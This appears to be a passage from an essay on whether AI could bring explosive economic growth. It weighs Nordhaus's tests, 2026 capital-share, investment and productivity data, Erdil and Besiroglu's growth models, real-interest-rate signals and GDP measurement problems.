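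The tests apply to only one route to an explosion. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates even though the rate of innovation is constant. The results are therefore evidence against a gradual takeover by information capital that was already under way by 2015. They are much weaker evidence about the model of Davidson and colleagues, in which AI speeds up innovation itself and growth may not accelerate much until AI can do enough of the research.

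The dates come from extending past trends, which Nordhaus himself calls a primitive exercise.

### Capital income and computing investment in 2026

Capital's share has kept rising. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that workers received 53.0 percent of output in the nonfarm business sector, the lowest share since records began in 1947. Nordhaus counts all other income as capital's, which makes capital's share 47 percent. If it rises at his rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80 percent around 2096, close to his original date of 2100.

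A shorter trend gives a very different date. Workers' share was 54.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). If it kept falling by 1.1 points every six months, capital's share would reach 80 percent around 2041. But part of that fall is probably a correction to the data, because the government lowered its estimates of labour costs for 2024 and 2025 in the meantime. Capital's share can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, and Nordhaus cautioned that economists did not understand the earlier rise well.

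Investment in computing has changed more. Nordhaus was surprised to find that computers had become a smaller part of the capital stock in the latest years he studied. Spending on data centres and their chips has since climbed sharply, as Carollo, Crane and colleagues document in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026).

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, or more than 2 percent of US GDP, though the companies spend some of it abroad. Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion. In PJ Media's *AI Spending and Hiring Are Driving the Economy* (2026), Skanda Amarnath of the research group Employ America estimates that the types of spending most closely tied to the AI boom total well over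 7.5 percent of GDP.

Even this boom would leave information capital a small part of all US capital, which Korinek and colleagues put at about 3.5 years of GDP. If AI-related spending stayed at 7.5 percent of GDP and a fifth of the capital stock it built wore out each year, that stock would level off at about 0.4 years of GDP, or roughly a tenth of the total.

High investment is evidence that companies expect a lot from AI, but it doesn't show what AI has achieved. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it. US GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second. *US growth boosted by AI, but no sign of a turning point* (2026) describes business investment as a major support for growth that would otherwise look weak, and reports that economists still put the underlying trend at around 2 percent.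 The investment also adds less to GDP than companies spend, because they import much of the equipment.

### US productivity by late 2026

Productivity growth has picked up since Nordhaus wrote. The table shows growth in output per hour in the nonfarm business sector.

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
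| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, as an annual rate | 3.6% |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are revised and come from Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish report on the same data release. Growth is clearly faster than in the 2010s, but it slowed after 2024 while AI use was spreading. If AI had caused most of the improvement, one would expect growth to have sped up instead.

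Productivity data for a single quarter are a poor guide. In August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) estimated productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4 percent, and in November it raised the estimate to 2.1 percent. A more important revision came earlier, in March, when the Bureau lowered its estimates of hours worked for six consecutive quarters and left output unchanged. This raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year.

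Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to productivity growth. Feng (2026) interviewed two of them in July for *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. Jason Furman, a former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019, or roughly a thirtieth of the 14 percent or so by which productivity rose. If the whole effect came after the launch of ChatGPT, AI added about 0.14 points a year, close to the lowest forecasts. Furman expects productivity growth to settle at around 2.5 percent a year, well below the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

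Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, accepts that AI has raised productivity in some fields, such as radiology, but does not think it explains the productivity gains in the economy as a whole. He calculates that the gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, which was falling in 2026. He was speaking before the strong third quarter and the upward revision to the second, so the data may no longer show that decline.

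Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve support the sceptics' view of recent productivity growth. They conclude that AI's effect on productivity is small so far and that the pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI, but they still think large and lasting effects are likely. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports that higher investment and heavier use of equipment and labour explain much of the improvement. Government policy may also have contributed. In The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026), economists say that trade and immigration policies have reduced hiring.

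### Growth over millennia

Nordhaus's productivity data start in 1890, but over a much longer period, growth has sped up enormously. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments for and against another acceleration. It uses semi-endogenous growth theory to explain both the ancient acceleration and steady modern growth.

For most of history, better farming fed more people, more people had more ideas, and some of those ideas improved farming further. This loop made growth accelerate until around 1900, when people in richer countries began having fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people. Since then, average incomes in the United States have kept growing by about 2 percent a year.

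AI could restore the loop, because firms can use extra output to build more AI workers. If machines do all the research, Aghion and colleagues' condition for explosive growth becomes $a+r>1$, where $a$ is the share of production that machines do and $r$ is the returns to research. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32 for $r$, so growth explodes once machines do more than 68% of production.

A simplified calculation shows why the two periods suggest opposite futures. If the loop is complete ($a = 1$), growth rises by about a quarter each time the economy doubles. The time left before growth explodes is then $1/(0.32\,g)$, where $g$ is the current growth rate.

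| Current growth per year | Years until growth explodes |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,100 |
| 1% | 310 |
| 2% | 156 |
| 10% | 31 |

An economy that starts out growing by 0.1 percent a year needs about 2,800 years to reach 1 percent growth, so in most centuries nobody would notice any acceleration. But an economy that was growing by 2 percent a year in 1900 would have reached 10 percent by 2025. No rich country came close to that rate, which is good evidence that the loop was no longer working.

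Extrapolating from the last century gives 2 percent annual growth, while extrapolating from the last several thousand years gives explosive growth. More historical data would not settle which forecast is right, because no past economy could manufacture workers. The answer depends on whether AI can accelerate growth as a rising population once did.

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that economists dispute how reliable the ancient figures are and how well the theory fits them. They also give some weight to the view that institutions, such as secure property rights, explain growth better than population does. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one commenter argues that acceleration comes in runs, so after about 40 years of relative stagnation, slow growth would be likely to continue for a while even if the long-run trend still pointed upwards.

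### Even odds by 2100

Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They count growth as explosive if world output in a year is at least 30 percent above its previous peak, which excludes a rebound after a disaster. They cite Tom Davidson's earlier estimate of a 30 percent chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

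One of their arguments does not need faster research at all. They calculate that investment alone could bring growth of 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs no more than

$$\$150{,}000\times s^{10/7}$$

where $s$ is the share of output that people save. Hardware that matches the human brain, at $10^{15}$ calculations a second, would cost about $15,000 per worker. A saving rate of 20 percent would then be enough, and many countries save that much.

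This calculation depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. If the brain does $10^{16}$ calculations a second, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce. Restrepo's estimates go up to $10^{18}$. Cheaper hardware or more efficient software would lower the cost. Erdil and Besiroglu assume constant hardware prices to be cautious.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine counterarguments and think none rules out explosive growth. Regulation could prevent it, but governments would probably have to cooperate worldwide for a long time while AI became cheaper to build and more tempting to use. Land and energy could run short. AI might be hard to control, automation might be slow, and people might prefer goods and services that other people provide. They complain that many of these objections include no numbers, so nobody can tell whether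 a shortage of energy, for example, would limit growth to 5 percent or to 50.

The complaint is fair, but a limit may exist even if nobody has measured it. They also warn against high confidence in their own estimate, because it extends economic models far beyond the conditions under which anyone has tested them.

### The interest-rate test

Investors have money at stake on future growth, so bond prices might reveal what they expect. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to infer these expectations. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and both push interest rates up. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) likewise argues that beliefs about AI should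 affect even US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection to AI.

In the simplest case, the real interest rate is

$$r=\rho+\frac{g}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption per person, and $\varepsilon$ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. Chow and colleagues set $\rho$ at 1 percent and $\varepsilon$ at 1. Expected growth of 1 percent then gives a real interest rate of 2 percent, which is not far from actual rates in rich countries. Expected growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

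Korinek and Suh's model uses the same rule. It sets impatience at 4 percent and $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, so growth of 18 percent implies an interest rate of 40 percent, which is what capital earns in the model after wear and tear.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters. When forecasters raised their long-term growth forecasts by 1 percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. If that relationship held, a jump in expected growth from 1 to 30 percent would raise real rates by about 15 points. But growth expectations explained at most about a quarter of the variation in rates.

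At the end of 2022, the ten-year real rate in the United States was 1.6 percent. In the online post that first set out the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year rates were low as well. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

Low interest rates are more compatible with explosive growth than this suggests, because they mainly rule out investors being nearly certain that it will happen. Suppose investors expect growth of 1 percent a year but see some chance that it will jump to 30 percent in ten years and stay there. The table applies the version of the rule that accounts for uncertainty, with the same values, to a bond that pays out after 30 years.

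| Chance of the jump | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 21.3% |

A 10 percent chance of explosive growth adds only about a third of a percentage point to the interest rate. A bond's payout is worth very little to people who have become hundreds of times richer, so its price depends almost entirely on the case where growth stays slow. The same chance of human extinction would raise the rate by almost exactly as much. Changes in government borrowing or in the number of retired savers could easily hide an effect of that size.

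A rise in rates would also be hard to interpret. Real rates might rise by a full percentage point because investors had come to see a 25 percent chance of explosive growth, or because technology companies were competing with other borrowers for money to build data centres.

Some objections are to the rule itself. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues discuss one version of this problem, which they credit to Philip Trammell. If growth brings new products, such as a treatment that adds healthy years of life, people may value extra money in the future as much as they do now, however rich they become. They would then have no reason to save less, and interest rates would not rise. Rates would also stay low if people cared only about their income relative to everyone else's. Workers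 who fear losing their wages to AI might also save more, which would push rates down.

Nordhaus claims that real interest rates fall to zero as growth accelerates. This seems to conflict with his own model, in which each unit of capital produces more and more output, so I give more weight to Chow and colleagues' prediction.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today. Also, the company that builds transformative AI might not be listed on a stock market, or a government might take it over.

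### Why early data fit every scenario

Productivity statistics are not yet precise enough to tell the scenarios apart. By the start of 2028, AI has raised TFP by about 0.4 percent in the Anthropic Institute's modest scenario and by 0.9 percent in its substantial one. The March revision to hours worked changed the estimated level of US productivity by roughly 1 percent, about twice the gap between those two scenarios. In Jones and Tonetti's model, paths that end completely differently look alike for 75 years.

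Productivity could also fall before it rises. Furman says some firms have hired many people to work out how to use AI but have not yet benefited. If a firm with 100 employees hires five more to do this, its output per worker drops by almost 5 percent until their work raises output. Furman thinks that most firms have not really adopted AI, and that perhaps 10 percent have learned to use it well and made large gains. Average productivity across all three groups could stay flat for years while the successful group grew, but it would also stay flat if AI turned out to be useful only to that group.

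### What GDP misses when AI work is cheap

GDP counts goods and services at their market prices, so it can miss much of the benefit when AI makes something almost free. Suppose a household pays an accountant $500 a year for tax advice. It then switches to an AI service that gives equally good advice for $20 and spends the other $480 on restaurant meals.

The household's total spending is still $500. If statisticians treat the AI's advice as the same product at a lower price, they value it at the old price of $500 and add $480 of meals, so real consumption almost doubles. If they treat it as a new product, they record $20 of AI services and $480 of meals, and real consumption doesn't change.

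Such mistakes matter mainly for what households buy. As Nordhaus explains, if a restaurant uses cheap AI to plan its orders and wastes less food, the gain appears in the restaurant's productivity even if the statistics get the price of AI wrong. The error would grow if households spent more on AI. If AI made up 1 percent of consumer spending and statisticians missed a price fall of 30 percent a year, they would understate consumption growth by about a third of a percentage point a year, which is more than several published forecasts for AI's entire effect.

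GDP also gives less weight to a service as its share of spending shrinks, as happened with US computer manufacturing. This weighting is appropriate because a thousandth page of free legal advice is worth less to most people than the first. Extra output may even bring almost no benefit, as with the new apps that hardly anyone used.

Economic statistics would need to change if growth were very fast. Statisticians compare prices between periods, which is difficult when many products did not exist a year earlier. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore define explosive growth using figures that include new products and come from sufficiently frequent surveys.
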